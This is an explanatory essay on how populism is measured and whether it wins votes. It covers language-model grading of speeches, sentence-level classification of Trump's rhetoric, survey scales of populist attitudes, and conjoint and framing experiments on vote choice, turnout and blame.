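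Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 0.958 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.951, both in the modes that reason at length before answering. Their scores differed from the human scores by an average of about 0.13 and 0.15 points, respectively. Meta's Llama 4 Scout came last with 0.482 and an average difference of 0.41. It gave Erdoğan's campaign speech an average of 0.2, while the human coders gave it 2.0. Its five runs agreed with one another fairly well, so consistent scores from a model aren't necessarily correct.

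The best figures are less impressive than they look because the test was easy to pass. Eight of the twelve speeches had human scores of 0.2 or less, and the three with high scores were all Erdoğan's. A grader who knew only which speeches were Erdoğan's, and gave his four a 2 and the other eight a 0, would get an intraclass correlation of about 0.82 by the same formula. If the grader instead gave Erdoğan's international speech a 0, the correlation would be 0.98, higher than GPT-5's or Qwen3's.

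Only one speech had a human score between 0.2 and 1.7. It was a famous speech by Đukanović, which scored 0.5 because one coder gave it 0 and another gave it 1. GPT-5 gave it 0 all five times, and nobody can say whether that was a mistake. The study therefore shows very little about how models would score middling speeches, such as the one about the ferry, which human graders also find hardest. The database has also been public since 2022, so some of the scores may have been in the models' training data.

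Models also tend to compress the scale, scoring a little high near 0 and a little low near 2. GPT-5 averaged 1.7 on the campaign speech that the coders had given 2.0. Jung and colleagues think the pattern is regular enough to correct. Comparing uncorrected machine scores with older human scores would make strongly populist leaders seem to have become less populist when they hadn't.

Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so agreement can probably rise above 0.95, but only a larger and more varied set of speeches can show how good the grading is. Qwen3's success is already useful because its weights are public, so other researchers can run the identical model and check the scores. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that open-weight models often match commercial ones at classifying political texts in general.

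### One sentence at a time

A single score for a speech doesn't show which parts of it are populist. *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis, 2025) classifies individual sentences instead. (Aslanidis is the scholar who calls populism a frame.) Four students at Yale labelled some 15,000 sentences from 70 speeches of Trump's 2016 campaign as neutral, anti-elitist, people-centric or both. They marked 92.6 per cent as neutral, so even a speaker whom almost everyone calls a populist spends most of a speech on other things.

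The researchers then tested how well machines could reproduce the labels, using a score called F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and lower for one that misses populist sentences or flags others by mistake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.57 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.50, each given only a short definition. A program that had learned telltale words and phrases from the students' labels ("rigged", "donors", "special interests") scored 0.63. RoBERTa, a small, older language model that the researchers had trained on the same labels, scored highest, at 0.75. When their own expert relabelled the test sentences, RoBERTa's labels matched the expert's more often than the students' labels did.

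The large models did less well here than with whole speeches, but the tasks were very different. Jung and colleagues gave their models ten worked examples and the full text. A single sentence such as "They are acting against you!" doesn't show who "they" are. Yet adding the preceding sentences made the results worse, perhaps because a populist sentence just before a non-populist one made it seem populist too. The large models' most common error was to label too many sentences populist. Gemini flagged 20 per cent of Trump's test sentences, while the students flagged 7 per cent.

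However, RoBERTa had learned to recognise features of Trump's speeches rather than populism in general, and its score fell to 0.51 on six speeches by European politicians, below the scores of both Gemini and Qwen3. Surprisingly, the human coders marked 27 per cent of the sentences by Tsipras as populist, but only 1.2 per cent of those by Alice Weidel of the AfD. One speech is far too little to show that Weidel isn't a populist, but the result fits the suspicion that people often call nativists populists because of their nativism.

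To compare campaigns, the researchers turned the labels into an index. A sentence earns one point if it is anti-elitist or people-centric and three if it is both, and there is a bonus when one sentence is anti-elitist and its neighbour is people-centric. Trump averaged 1.67 points per hundred sentences in the 2016 primaries, 6.30 in that year's general election, 2.44 in the 2020 campaign and 1.50 in 2024. Chalkidis and his co-authors conclude that Trump used populism strategically rather than out of ideology. The change is large and real, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a sincere socialist may also talk less about socialism in some years than in others.

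The index can give a high score to a speech that lacks the frame. Chalkidis and colleagues say that the two components have to work together before a speech counts as populist, yet a candidate who praised the people in every sentence and never mentioned an elite would earn a hundred points per hundred sentences. A holistic grader would give that speech a 0, so reading the whole speech is the better way to decide whether it contains the frame. Sentence labels are more useful for finding where in a speech the frame occurs. In Trump's case, nearly 40 per cent of the people-centric sentences came in the last fifth.

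### Asking the audience

No transcript shows whether the listeners believed it. To find out, researchers ask citizens how far they agree with a series of statements, and call the result populist attitudes. *Neither a Trait nor Wildly Fluctuating* traces the practice to work by Hawkins and others from 2010 onwards. A German election survey of 2017 used nine statements, three for each of three components. One of the statements on anti-elitism was "Politicians talk too much and take too little action". For the belief that the people are all alike, one was "Ordinary people all pull together", and for popular sovereignty, "The people, not the politicians, should make our most important policy decisions". Other surveys ask about a Manichaean outlook instead of likeness. (Statements against politicians raise a separate difficulty where the politicians in office are populists themselves.)

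Most researchers then average the components. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, argue that this contradicts the definition. Survey researchers had studied each component for decades under other names, such as political cynicism for anti-elitism, so populist attitudes are a new idea only if the term means holding all the components at once. An average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, so a person who rejects part of populism can still score as a strong populist. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen propose using the lowest component score instead. Researchers who want to classify people as populist or not can set a threshold and count only those who pass it on every component.

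Two invented respondents show the difference. Marta thinks all politicians are crooks and wants a referendum on everything, but doesn't believe that ordinary people agree about anything. Colin mildly agrees with all nine statements. Their scores range from 1 to 5.

| | Anti-elitism | Sovereignty | People all alike | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
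| Colin | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

By the average, Marta is the more populist of the two. By the lowest score it is Colin, and by a wide margin. With a threshold of 3.5 on each component, Colin is a populist and Marta isn't. (In real surveys, Wuttke and colleagues first rescale the answers so that each one shows how a person compares with the rest of the sample.)

Like Marta, many of the Germans in the survey had strong anti-elitist views but didn't see the people as alike. The two rules still gave fairly similar results in that survey, with a correlation of 0.89. But on another scale, which includes the Manichaean outlook, the correlation was 0.64 in the United States and 0.39 in France, even though both rules used the same answers. When Wuttke and colleagues counted as populists only people in the top quarter on every component, about 5 per cent of the Germans qualified. On the other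 scale, 0.6 per cent of the Americans did, or about three people in a sample of 500.

The lowest-score rule is the one that matches the definition, and it follows the same logic for citizens as for speeches, where a speech with no elite in it scores 0. Its drawback is that a person's whole score can depend on one component, so a badly worded statement about whether people "pull together" could cause a populist to be classified as a non-populist. Wuttke and colleagues accept that a researcher who thinks the components can partly replace one another may choose an intermediate rule, such as multiplying the component scores. They also admit that the top-quarter cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

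The choice of rule matters most for research on distrust. In data from nine countries, people with high average scores tended to distrust parties, government and parliament. But of the three components, only anti-elitism was consistently associated with distrust, and in every country the link between populism and distrust was significantly different when Wuttke and colleagues used each person's lowest component score instead of the average. A survey that averages the components and reports that populists distrust parliament may have found only that people who dislike politicians distrust parliament.

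## Does the frame win votes?

Chalkidis and colleagues' sentence scores rank 2016 as the most populist of Donald Trump's three general-election campaigns and 2024 as the least. Trump won both of those elections and lost in 2020, when his score was in between. These results are almost no evidence of whether the frame wins votes, because the opponent, the economy and Trump's own record changed from one election to the next.

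Populism is thin-centred, so voters nearly always meet it together with a host ideology. Someone may vote for the AfD because they like hearing that a corrupt elite has betrayed the people, or only because they want fewer immigrants. The vote is the same in both cases, so results from more elections wouldn't show whether the frame won it.

Surveys of real voters run into the same difficulty. *Comparing Revealed and Expressed Populism* describes the resulting disagreement, using Germany as its case. Studies that match people's attitudes to their votes suggest that populist attitudes drive support for populist parties of the left and the right, but experiments suggest that most of this support comes from the parties' positions on issues such as immigration and globalisation. The surveys can also mislead about cause and effect, since people may learn to distrust the elite from a party they already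 supported for other reasons.

Campaign researchers often test a message as a whole, which is reasonable if they only want to know whether to use it. Etelson and Abbott (2026), in *Why the Democrats' Path Back to Power Runs Through the Kitchen Table*, present a test of messages for the American midterm elections as a victory for economic populism. According to *Kitchen Table Populism Wins*, the research group's own summary, nearly every message of this type beat the Republican message among persuadable voters, and the best one did well even among Republicans. But because these messages put economic grievances in populist terms, their success may be due to the economics, the populism or the combination, and testing only the combination can't show which.

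### How an experiment takes the bundle apart

Researchers can separate the two by inventing the candidates. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles whose features vary at random. In *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric*, Dai and Kustov (2023) showed 1,004 Americans four pairs of candidates for their own party's nomination to the House of Representatives. The candidates varied in former job, political experience, policies and campaign message. The message could praise the people or not, attack the establishment or defend it, and treat the public as having one will or many opinions. The appendix also lists whether the candidate was leading or trailing in the polls.

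Because the experiment assigns candidates' traits at random, populist candidates are no more likely than the others to oppose immigration. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose voters care only about policy, not rhetoric. The table gives the share of contests each kind of candidate would win.

| | Policy the voter likes | Policy the voter dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Populist message | 54% | 46% |
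| Plain message | 54% | 46% |

The four cells together show that the message makes no difference. But a real election might offer only the top left cell and the bottom right one, a populist with a popular policy against a plain speaker with an unpopular policy. The populist would then win by eight points because of the policy, but commentators would credit the populist rhetoric.

Conjoint experiments usually measure how much one feature changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other features. An effect of four percentage points could mean that people choose a candidate 52 per cent of the time with the feature and 48 per cent without it.

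Vignette experiments also use random assignment. Researchers randomly give each respondent one version of a short text, such as a speech or a candidate's statement, and compare the reactions of people who read different versions. A vignette can sound more like real politics than a list of features, but it tests fewer things at once.

Dai and Kustov found no statistically significant effect of any populist component, alone or combined with the others. But a candidate whose position on immigration or the economy matched that of the respondent's party gained 7 to 8 points, whatever the rhetoric.

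A study can also miss a real effect because it is too small, so Dai and Kustov ran a second test. They decided that an effect of less than four points in either direction would be too small to matter politically, then found that the plausible range for each populist feature lay wholly within those limits. This is better evidence than merely failing to find an effect, but it doesn't rule out a gain of two points, which would matter to some candidates.

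### Four points, on average

Lendway's working paper *Populism and Vote Choice* pools 22 studies from ten countries, all of which randomly assigned populist appeals or parts of them. Appeals that combined people-centrism with anti-elitism raised support by 4 points on average, with a margin of error of about 2 points. People-centrism alone raised it by 5 points. Anti-elitism alone lowered it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

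The estimates vary widely around the averages. The table shows the lowest and highest for each country, in percentage points, with a dash where the analysis has no estimate.

| Country | Both together | Anti-elitism alone | People-centrism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +7 to +31 | −1 to +22 | 0 to +24 |
| Germany | −1 to 0 | −19 to +1 | 0 to +14 |
| France | +4 | +14 | +3 to +23 |
| Italy | +6 | – | +2 |
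| Spain | +5 | – | – |
| Japan | – | +3 | +8 |
| Finland | – | – | +6 |
| United Kingdom | – | – | +4 |
| Chile | +3 | – | – |
| Denmark | −1 | – | – |
| Pooled | +4 | −1 | +5 |

The highest American figure in every column comes from one experiment by Neerdaels and colleagues. *Populism and Vote Choice* warns that its largest figure may be an artifact of the sample size and of how the analysis turned ratings into votes. The highest French figures come from a sample of Yellow Vests, who had protested against their government and were not typical voters.

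Germany, by contrast, had the five worst results for anti-elitism. *Populism and Vote Choice* suggests this may be because Germany had no strong populist parties for most of the twentieth century. That is possible, but the German experiments also used some of the harshest wording.

*Issue trade‐offs and the politics of representation* (Kirkizh and colleagues, 2022) provides the best comparison between countries because it reports similar experiments in four of them. Participants chose between two candidates for the national parliament who had no party label and differed in their policies and views of political representation. The populist appeal gained about 6 points in Italy, 5 in Spain, 4 in France and nothing in Germany.

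The 4-point average comes from only ten estimates, including four from that one set of experiments and two from Lendway's own. The analysis uses Dai and Kustov's results for the separate components of the populist message, but not their result for the full message. The average is still the best single figure available, but a few more null results could easily lower it.

The figure for people-centrism should be read with even more care, because much of what the analysis counts as people-centrism isn't especially populist. It includes promises to "defend citizens' interests" and to "strengthen direct democracy", which many liberals and Greens would also make. Dai and Kustov wrote one set of messages about a people with a single will and another about a people with many legitimate opinions. The analysis counts both as people-centrism, and each gained about 1 point.

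So the part of the frame that most reliably wins votes is one populists share with ordinary democrats. The pluralist at the county hospital could also promise to listen to patients, and might well gain votes by doing so.

### Overthrow the elite, or just stop the parties abusing power?

Much of the variation in anti-elitism comes from word choice. In *The Populist Marketplace*, Neuner and Wratil (2022) showed Germans five pairs of candidates for the Bundestag, the national parliament. Each candidate had two priorities, which could be populist or ordinary (fighting crime, for example), and positions on refugees, taxes on the rich, the European Union and trade.

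In the three versions of the experiment in *Populism and Vote Choice*, candidates who promised to "overthrow the political elite" lost 6 to 11 points of support. Promising to "end the abuse of power by the parties" made no difference, while promising to defend citizens' interests or strengthen direct democracy helped. Candidates also gained support by wanting to deport many refugees or tax the rich, and lost it by opposing the EU or globalisation. So even the host ideologies of populist parties include some positions that voters like and others that they only tolerate.

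Neuner and Wratil also found that Germans who agreed that politicians were crooked and the people should decide were no keener than anyone else on a candidate who promised to act on those beliefs. The researchers had expected that people with these populist attitudes might respond more to populist priorities.

*Populism and Candidate Support in the US* covers both this experiment and its American replication, which Neuner and Wratil carried out with Bruno Castanho Silva. In the summer of 2019, they gave 1,505 Americans a similar choice. This time, calls to end the parties' abuse of power gained votes, about 6 points by the calculation in *Populism and Vote Choice*. Calls to overthrow the elite no longer clearly lost votes, and calls to strengthen direct democracy no longer gained them. Calls to tax the rich had the largest effect. Respondents' populist attitudes again made no difference to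 which appeals they liked.

"Fight political corruption" also did well with the Americans. The researchers classed it as a populist priority, although plenty of people who aren't populists want it too. Anti-elitism seems more popular the closer it is to an ordinary complaint about misconduct.

Ferrari (2024), in *The effect of combining a populist rhetoric into right-wing positions*, tested this combination more directly by comparing populist right-wing candidates in the United States with otherwise similar non-populist candidates. *Populism and Vote Choice* puts the gains in that experiment at about 1 point each for anti-elitism and people-centrism.

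### The same argument from somebody you like

In a conjoint experiment, populism is one line in a profile that people may skim. *Winning Votes and Changing Minds* (Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil, 2025) tests it as part of an argument that a politician might really make. Its vignette experiment, with 8,890 British respondents in March 2022, is much larger than most of the other experiments, and its results are less encouraging for populists.

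Respondents first gave their opinion on one of nine issues, ranging from foreign aid, on which Britons have firm views, to an undersea electricity cable to Iceland, on which hardly any do. They then saw a photograph and short biography of an invented candidate and said how much they would want to vote for that person. Next, they received the candidate's argument for or against the policy, in either populist or plain language. There were 36 arguments in all, one for each combination of issue, side and language. Finally, respondents answered both questions again.

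The two kinds of argument shared a middle part that stated the candidate's position. Only the opening and the ending differed. An invented pair gives the idea. The plain version:

> Our winters are long and our power stations are old. **We should build the cable to Iceland.** It would give us a steadier supply.

And the populist version:

> Honest, hard-working people are paying for the mistakes of useless politicians. **We should build the cable to Iceland.** It's time those out-of-touch elites did something for the rest of us.

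Candidates who used populist arguments lost 0.06 standard deviations of support compared with those who argued plainly. A standard deviation measures how widely answers differ from person to person. If it were one point on the five-point scale, the loss would equal one respondent in every 17 marking the candidate down by a point. The loss is statistically significant but tiny. Respondents disliked the populist wording about as much when they shared the candidate's position as when they opposed it.

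The penalty for populist language came from people with weak populist attitudes. People with strong populist attitudes didn't punish it, but Kollberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether this group rewarded it or was indifferent.

On the issues themselves, populist and plain arguments changed opinions equally on average. This average conceals two opposite effects. Among respondents who had liked the candidate from the biography, a populist argument was more persuasive than a plain one. Among those who hadn't, it was less persuasive. The respondents' own populist attitudes made no difference here, so it mattered who was speaking and not whether the listener already believed in a corrupt elite. (An AI that asked for authority would presumably face the same condition.)

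Kollberg and colleagues explain this by group loyalty. Populist rhetoric invites listeners to side with the good people against the elite, and they do so more readily when they see the speaker as one of their own. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it measured how much people wanted to vote for the candidate, not whether they felt they belonged to the same group. It is still impressive that so little prior sympathy made a difference, since the respondents had known these candidates for perhaps half a minute, while many of Trump's supporters had followed him for years.

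The results create a difficulty for populists who want to gain voters, because populist arguments work best on their existing supporters and can put off the people they still need to win over. This may be less of a problem for a party with 15 per cent of the vote than for a candidate who needs a majority.

### When "the people" means a policy

All these experiments rely on the assumption that researchers can add populism to a message without adding anything else. Neuner tested this assumption and discussed the results in PsyPost's *Populist appeals often signal ideology even when no policies are mentioned*. In the experiment, 1,403 Americans compared pairs of politicians who used phrases from earlier studies. They judged which of the two was more likely to say that politicians should always listen to the people, which was more conservative, and which would want less immigration.

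The phrases "the people", "the American people" and "honest, hard-working citizens" made a politician seem about equally people-centric. But "the American people" and "honest, hard-working citizens" also made the politician seem more conservative and more opposed to immigration, while "the people" did not. The politicians had said nothing about immigration, so the respondents must have inferred their positions from the views people usually express alongside such phrases.

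When Neuner repeated the experiment with 690 Britons, "the British people" signalled opposition to immigration even more strongly. "Corrupt elites" also signalled it, though in the United States the phrase had not signalled any particular policy position.

This matters for Kollberg and colleagues' British results, because the populist arguments they tested often mentioned the British people. Respondents knew where the candidate stood on one issue, such as the Icelandic cable, and had to guess the rest. Some may have marked the candidate down because they guessed that anyone who talked like this wanted to keep foreigners out. If so, part of the penalty was for assumed nativism. Nobody has measured how large that part is, and the same guess should have attracted some voters.

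Other phrases have the opposite defect and hardly seem populist. When asked which politician was more likely to call the political class crooked, respondents in the American experiment picked those who attacked "corrupt elites" about 64 per cent of the time. They picked those who criticised "Washington insiders" close to 50 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. An experiment that relied on such a phrase could find no effect of anti-elitism simply because participants didn't recognise the phrase as anti-elitist.

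Researchers can reduce the problem by stating each candidate's policies, as Dai and Kustov did for immigration and the economy. Party labels may also help. Neuner told half of the American participants each politician's party, and among them the phrase "the American people" did less to make a politician seem conservative. The evidence that labels had this effect was weaker for the other phrases.

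In *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang found that populist language could stir up hostility to minorities. In a comparison study about countries that compete for American jobs, economic nationalism made people more hostile to those countries, but economic populist language didn't. Bonikowski and Zhang conclude that attacks on the elite have become a coded appeal to ethnic nationalism only because American politicians have combined the two for so long that audiences associate them.

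If they are right, there may be no pure populist rhetoric for an experiment to test, at least in a country whose voters have heard a lot of it. A researcher can remove immigration from a speech, but listeners will still remember it from earlier ones. Separating populism from its host ideology is still worth attempting, because otherwise every vote for a nativist would count as evidence for the power of populism. But an estimated effect of, say, 4 points probably includes some votes won by the host ideology.

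### Getting supporters to the polls

A speech can also win an election by bringing out supporters who would have stayed at home. Most conjoint experiments can't detect this because they make everyone choose a candidate. In an experiment published in 2026, Dai and Kustov added the option of abstaining. Some 3,500 Americans each judged eight pairs of candidates, and they abstained in 16 per cent of the roughly 28,000 contests.

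Having at least one populist candidate in the contest raised the chance of voting by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 27.4 points for having at least one candidate whose policies the respondent shared. So people turned out mainly when somebody on the ballot agreed with them, and populist rhetoric added very little.

Respondents with populist attitudes were slightly more likely to vote when a candidate they agreed with spoke like a populist. Other respondents were no more likely to stay at home. In the British experiment, by contrast, non-populists penalised populist language, but people can like a candidate a little less and still vote for that candidate. The larger sample also showed a very small gain in vote choice that the 2022 experiment had not detected, again far smaller than the effect of policy.

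The 1.5-point increase in turnout counts votes for either candidate, so a populist who frightened opponents into voting would also raise turnout, but would be worse off. The figure is also based on what respondents said they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them. Respondents who reported abstaining in the 2024 presidential election abstained more often in the experiment, but the correlation was only 0.21.

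In a Turkish experiment, *Populist appeals, emotions, and political mobilization* (2024), people responded more strongly to a call for action on an issue when it was worded in populist terms. A populist party had governed Turkey for many years by then, so anti-elite appeals can evidently still move people living under a populist government. But responding to a call for action isn't the same as voting, so the American figure is more relevant to elections.

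### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what they asked people to do and in what they compared populism with.

| Experiment | Respondents' task | Alternative to the populist message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuner and Wratil, Germany | Choose one of two candidates | Other priorities, such as fighting crime | Gains or losses, depending on the phrase |
| Dai and Kustov, United States, 2022 | Choose one of two candidates | Pluralist or pro-establishment messages | No detectable effect |
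| The later American experiment | Choose one of two, or abstain | Pluralist messages without moral attacks | Very small gain, and 1.5 points more turnout |
| Kollberg and colleagues, United Kingdom | Rate one candidate twice | The same argument in plain language | Loss of 0.06 standard deviations |

Voters rating a single candidate can express mild distaste without helping a rival, but voters who have to choose between two will pick the one they find less unappealing. The same voter might therefore give a populist a lower rating in the British experiment and choose that populist in an American one. This explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the German and American conjoint experiments used the same kind of choice and still found different results for the same phrases.

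The message a populist appeal is compared with matters at least as much. "Defend citizens' interests" may appeal to voters more than a dull priority does, but it may do no better than a warm pluralist message about listening to everyone. Averages across experiments mix these comparisons together, so when *Populism and Vote Choice* reports a gain for people-centrism, that gain is relative to whatever the original researchers used in its place.

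In a real campaign, people also answer the populist's accusations. If a populist says that the council has sold the county out, the council can publish its accounts and a newspaper can interview both. In the British experiment, nobody answered the candidate. The conjoints gave each candidate a rival with a message, but the two never responded to each other. A good reply might cancel the populist's gain. But voters in a real campaign hear the same accusation for months, so small effects might accumulate.

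None of these experiments reproduces a leader's voice, gestures or fame. Weyland would say that they therefore don't test populism, because for him it consists in a leader's direct hold on followers. They do test it on the ideational definition, but a gifted speaker might still gain more from the frame than an invented candidate in a paragraph of text.

Two studies of blame suggest that attacks on those in power can work better than the pooled figure for anti-elitism implies. In *Framing blame*, people who read news articles blaming political elites for an important national problem became more inclined to vote for a populist party, and the biggest governing party lost support among them. *Blameocracy* (2025) looks beyond survey experiments to politicians' Twitter messages before an election. A politician's support rose in the week after days when their messages only blamed others, especially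 among people who got political news from social media. Days when they only claimed credit had no comparable effect.

The politicians in *Blameocracy* weren't necessarily populists, and a politician can blame a minister for a bad budget without condemning everyone in power. The timing of the attacks also isn't random, since politicians may attack when the news already favours them. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because there was no similar rise after days of credit-claiming. The two studies are compatible with the German conjoint if voters like to hear who caused a particular problem but dislike unexplained promises to overthrow an entire class of people.

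### How many votes, and whose?

An invented contest without party labels exaggerates how much rhetoric can change an election result. Suppose nine voters in ten follow their usual party regardless of what the candidates say, and the frame raises support by 4 points among the rest. The candidate's total then rises by 0.4 points. That could decide a very close race, but it couldn't raise a party from 5 per cent of the vote to 20. Party loyalty reduces the effect of policy positions in the same way, but that effect is larger to begin with. In Dai and Kustov's first experiment, a matching policy raised support by about twice the largest gain from populist rhetoric that was consistent with their data.

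In *Populism and Vote Choice*, people-centrism gained candidates 9 points among respondents who strongly distrusted elites and 3 points among everyone else. Attacks on the elite gained candidates only about 1 point among the strongly distrustful, which is within the margin of error. Among the other respondents, such attacks lost candidates about 4 points, though the evidence for that loss is weak.

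The single experiments in Germany and the United States mostly found no such difference between populist and other voters. They were smaller, so they could have missed it, and they classified people differently. Dai and Kustov counted as populist anyone who at least weakly accepted every component of populism, which was 56 per cent of their first sample. *Populism and Vote Choice* required strong agreement. A difference that appears only among strong believers would be hard to detect in such a broad group.

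The evidence suggests that the frame wins a few votes on average in some countries, and wins none or loses a few in others. It is most likely to help candidates whose listeners already like them, agree with their policies and distrust the elite. Even those listeners seem to respond more to the claim that they should rule than to the claim that their rulers are corrupt.

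## How does distrust become blame and a shared identity?

Two neighbours on the county hospital's waiting list can distrust the board equally and draw different conclusions. Anna thinks everyone who runs anything is the same, so she doesn't vote. Joan thinks the people of the county should run the hospital themselves, and looks for a candidate who agrees. Both would give a pollster the same answer about how far they trust the board, but only Joan has populist attitudes.

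Geurkink, Zaslove and colleagues looked for this difference in *Is populism about more than discontent?* (2019), using a survey of 1,351 Dutch people from spring 2018. The Netherlands suited the study because it had one left-wing and two right-wing populist parties. The survey measured political trust, populist attitudes and "external efficacy", the belief that politicians listen to citizens. People with little political trust were less likely to vote. People with strong populist attitudes were no more or less likely than others to vote, but they were more likely to choose a populist party. The analysis controlled for education, age, sex and views on the economy, culture and the European Union.

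Geurkink and colleagues conclude that distrust and populism are at least partly separate attitudes. Both are directed against the same thing, but only populism includes an alternative, which is that politics should follow the people's will. This would explain why distrust alone can end in apathy. If all politicians are dishonest, replacing them won't help and voting seems pointless, but someone who also believes that the people should rule has something to vote for.

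People with populist attitudes also seem more willing to act between elections. *Populism, Participation and Political Equality*, which uses surveys from nine European countries, found that they signed more petitions and took part in more political activity online, though they were no more likely to vote. Better-educated people usually take part in politics more than others, but this gap was smaller among people with populist attitudes.

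The two attitudes are still hard to separate in practice. Marcos-Marne and Sendra call the link between populism and low political trust a consistent finding, which is unsurprising, since people who think politicians are corrupt are unlikely to trust them. Wuttke and colleagues found that the link came mostly from the anti-elitism questions, which measure something very close to distrust. A single survey also can't show which attitude came first. But many people are like Anna, so it must take more than distrust to make someone think like Joan.

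### Blaming people instead of circumstances

One thing that turns distrust into blame is a culprit. The hospital's administrator attributed the 31-week wait to closed operating theatres and nursing vacancies. Psychologists call this a situational explanation because it traces the problem to circumstances. The populist attributed the same wait to "the crooks at the top", which is a dispositional explanation because it traces the problem to the character of the people responsible. Ordinary political criticism often falls between the two. A voter can hold the board responsible for a bad decision and want to replace it without thinking that anyone on it is wicked.

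Populists need dispositional blame, which attributes a problem to the bad character or motives of those in power. If the cause is a shortage of nurses, there is no one to overthrow, and an honest mistake can be corrected without transferring power to the people.

Busby, Gubler and Hawkins tested the effect of this difference on Americans in an experiment published in 2019. Participants wrote about the causes of a political problem and what to do about it. The wording of the questions steered them towards blaming either people (dispositional blame) or circumstances (situational blame), but they worked out for themselves who was to blame, without reading a populist speech. According to *Populism and Candidate Support in the US*, dispositional blame increased support for populists compared with situational blame, and the effect depended on how populist the participants already were.

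*Speaking populism* (2025) repeats the task on a much larger scale, with 18,984 volunteers from 155 countries who had just taken a quiz about populism on the website of *The Guardian*, a British newspaper. Each volunteer first chose the national problem that worried them most from a list that included inequality, immigration and the cost of health care. Half then had to say which "groups or individuals" were most responsible, why, and what should be done about them. The other half had to say which "events or circumstances" were the main cause and what should be done in response.

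The researchers counted an answer as populist only if the respondent blamed a politically powerful group and spoke well of a large group of ordinary people who were suffering. Research assistants coded 4,000 answers by hand, and a program trained on their decisions coded the rest. About 8 per cent of the people asked about circumstances gave a populist answer, compared with about 15 per cent of those asked about culprits.

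A small change of wording nearly doubled the amount of populism, but the great majority of people asked about culprits still didn't produce the frame. Of these people, 74 per cent named somebody responsible, but most of those who did evidently blamed a group without much power, or blamed a powerful group without mentioning a good people opposed to it.

Part of the increase is also built into the design. A powerful culprit was one of the two things that made an answer populist, and one of the two questions asked for a culprit, so that question was almost certain to produce more of them. It asked who was responsible, not what they were like, so a participant could have answered it by describing a minister's honest mistake. The result is better evidence that people can easily be led to talk in populist terms than that blame changes what they believe.

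The most interesting results concern who was willing to blame whom. Left-wingers and right-wingers both became more populist when they wrote about the economy or a lack of direction in government. But right-wingers who were worried about the environment did not respond to the question about culprits, and neither did left-wingers who were worried about immigration. *Speaking populism* explains this by host ideology. The left has a long tradition of blaming big business, so a left-winger who thinks about pollution has a villain ready. A right-winger may care just as much about the river but be reluctant to cast the factory owner in that role. (Most of the volunteers were left-wing, but with so many of them there were still thousands on the right.)

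Emotion may make blame more persuasive. In *They Did It*, Hameleers, Bos and de Vreese (2017) gave 721 people messages that blamed elites in emotional terms. The messages changed whom readers held responsible and strengthened their populist attitudes, most of all among people with weaker identity attachments. People evidently don't need a strong group identity beforehand to be persuaded. Some researchers also suspect that blaming elites makes hardship easier to bear. People in debt tend to feel ashamed if they blame themselves, but can feel angry instead if they blame the government. This could plausibly explain why people welcome someone to blame, but so far it is mainly a hypothesis.

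### From a culprit to a "we"

Anna and Joan might both blame the board but have nothing else in common. Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, suggests how they could come to see themselves as one group. People get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they like to think well of those groups. One way to do this is to think badly of a rival group. People also tend to exaggerate how alike the members of each group are and how much the groups differ.

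A populist message fits this description closely. Listeners hear that they belong to a decent, hard-working people, that their troubles are not their fault, and that a different group caused them. The theory also helps explain the odd word "homogeneous" in Mudde's definition. The belief that all the people want one thing, and that bankers and judges are all colluding, looks like an extreme form of the ordinary habit of seeing a group's members as alike.

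According to a related theory of protest, people act together when they think their group has suffered an injustice and see the group as a side in a political struggle. If that is right, a populist message should make people want to act as well as persuade them.

*The effects of populism as a social identity frame on persuasion* (Andreadis, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) tested both predictions on about 7,300 people in 15 countries. Participants read an invented news item about a coming fall in people's purchasing power. The control version gave only the facts. The other versions described the nation's citizens as hard-working victims and blamed politicians, immigrants, both or neither. The researchers measured how much readers agreed with the message and how willing they were to act on it, for example by sharing it or discussing it with people they knew.

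Blaming politicians made the news item more persuasive and more mobilising among readers who felt strongly deprived compared with other groups. This feeling, called relative deprivation, is a belief that society shares things out unfairly, and people who aren't poor can have it too. Blaming immigrants backfired, especially among readers who felt less deprived. The researchers had expected the opposite, and had predicted that blaming both groups would work best. They assigned the news items at random but couldn't do the same with feelings of deprivation, so some other difference between readers may explain why those who felt more deprived responded more.

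In *The Effects of Populist Identity Framing on Populist Attitudes Across Europe*, Hameleers, Schmuck and colleagues (2021) tested whether other versions of the same news item changed populist attitudes themselves. Some versions praised hard-working citizens, some attacked self-interested politicians, and some did both or neither. The table shows how far each element moved answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with the average answer underneath.

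| | Politicians are corrupt and out of touch | Ordinary people are good and alike | The people should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the people | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| Attack on politicians | +0.06 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Average answer | 5.25 | 4.33 | 5.47 |

These effects are tiny. A rise of 0.09 is equivalent to one reader in eleven ticking the next box up and the others giving the same answer as before. But readers saw only one short article, from a foundation they had never heard of, while a politician can repeat a message for years.

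Praising the people lowered readers' opinion of politicians at least as much as attacking politicians directly did. Social identity theory can explain this, since a reminder of "us" may be enough to bring "them" to mind. The attack raised anti-elitism by about 0.2 points among readers with little education and had almost no effect on those with the most. It also had a larger effect on people at the far left and far right. Readers who saw both the praise and the attack did not respond more strongly than the separate effects would predict, which counts somewhat against the view that populism draws its force from combining them.

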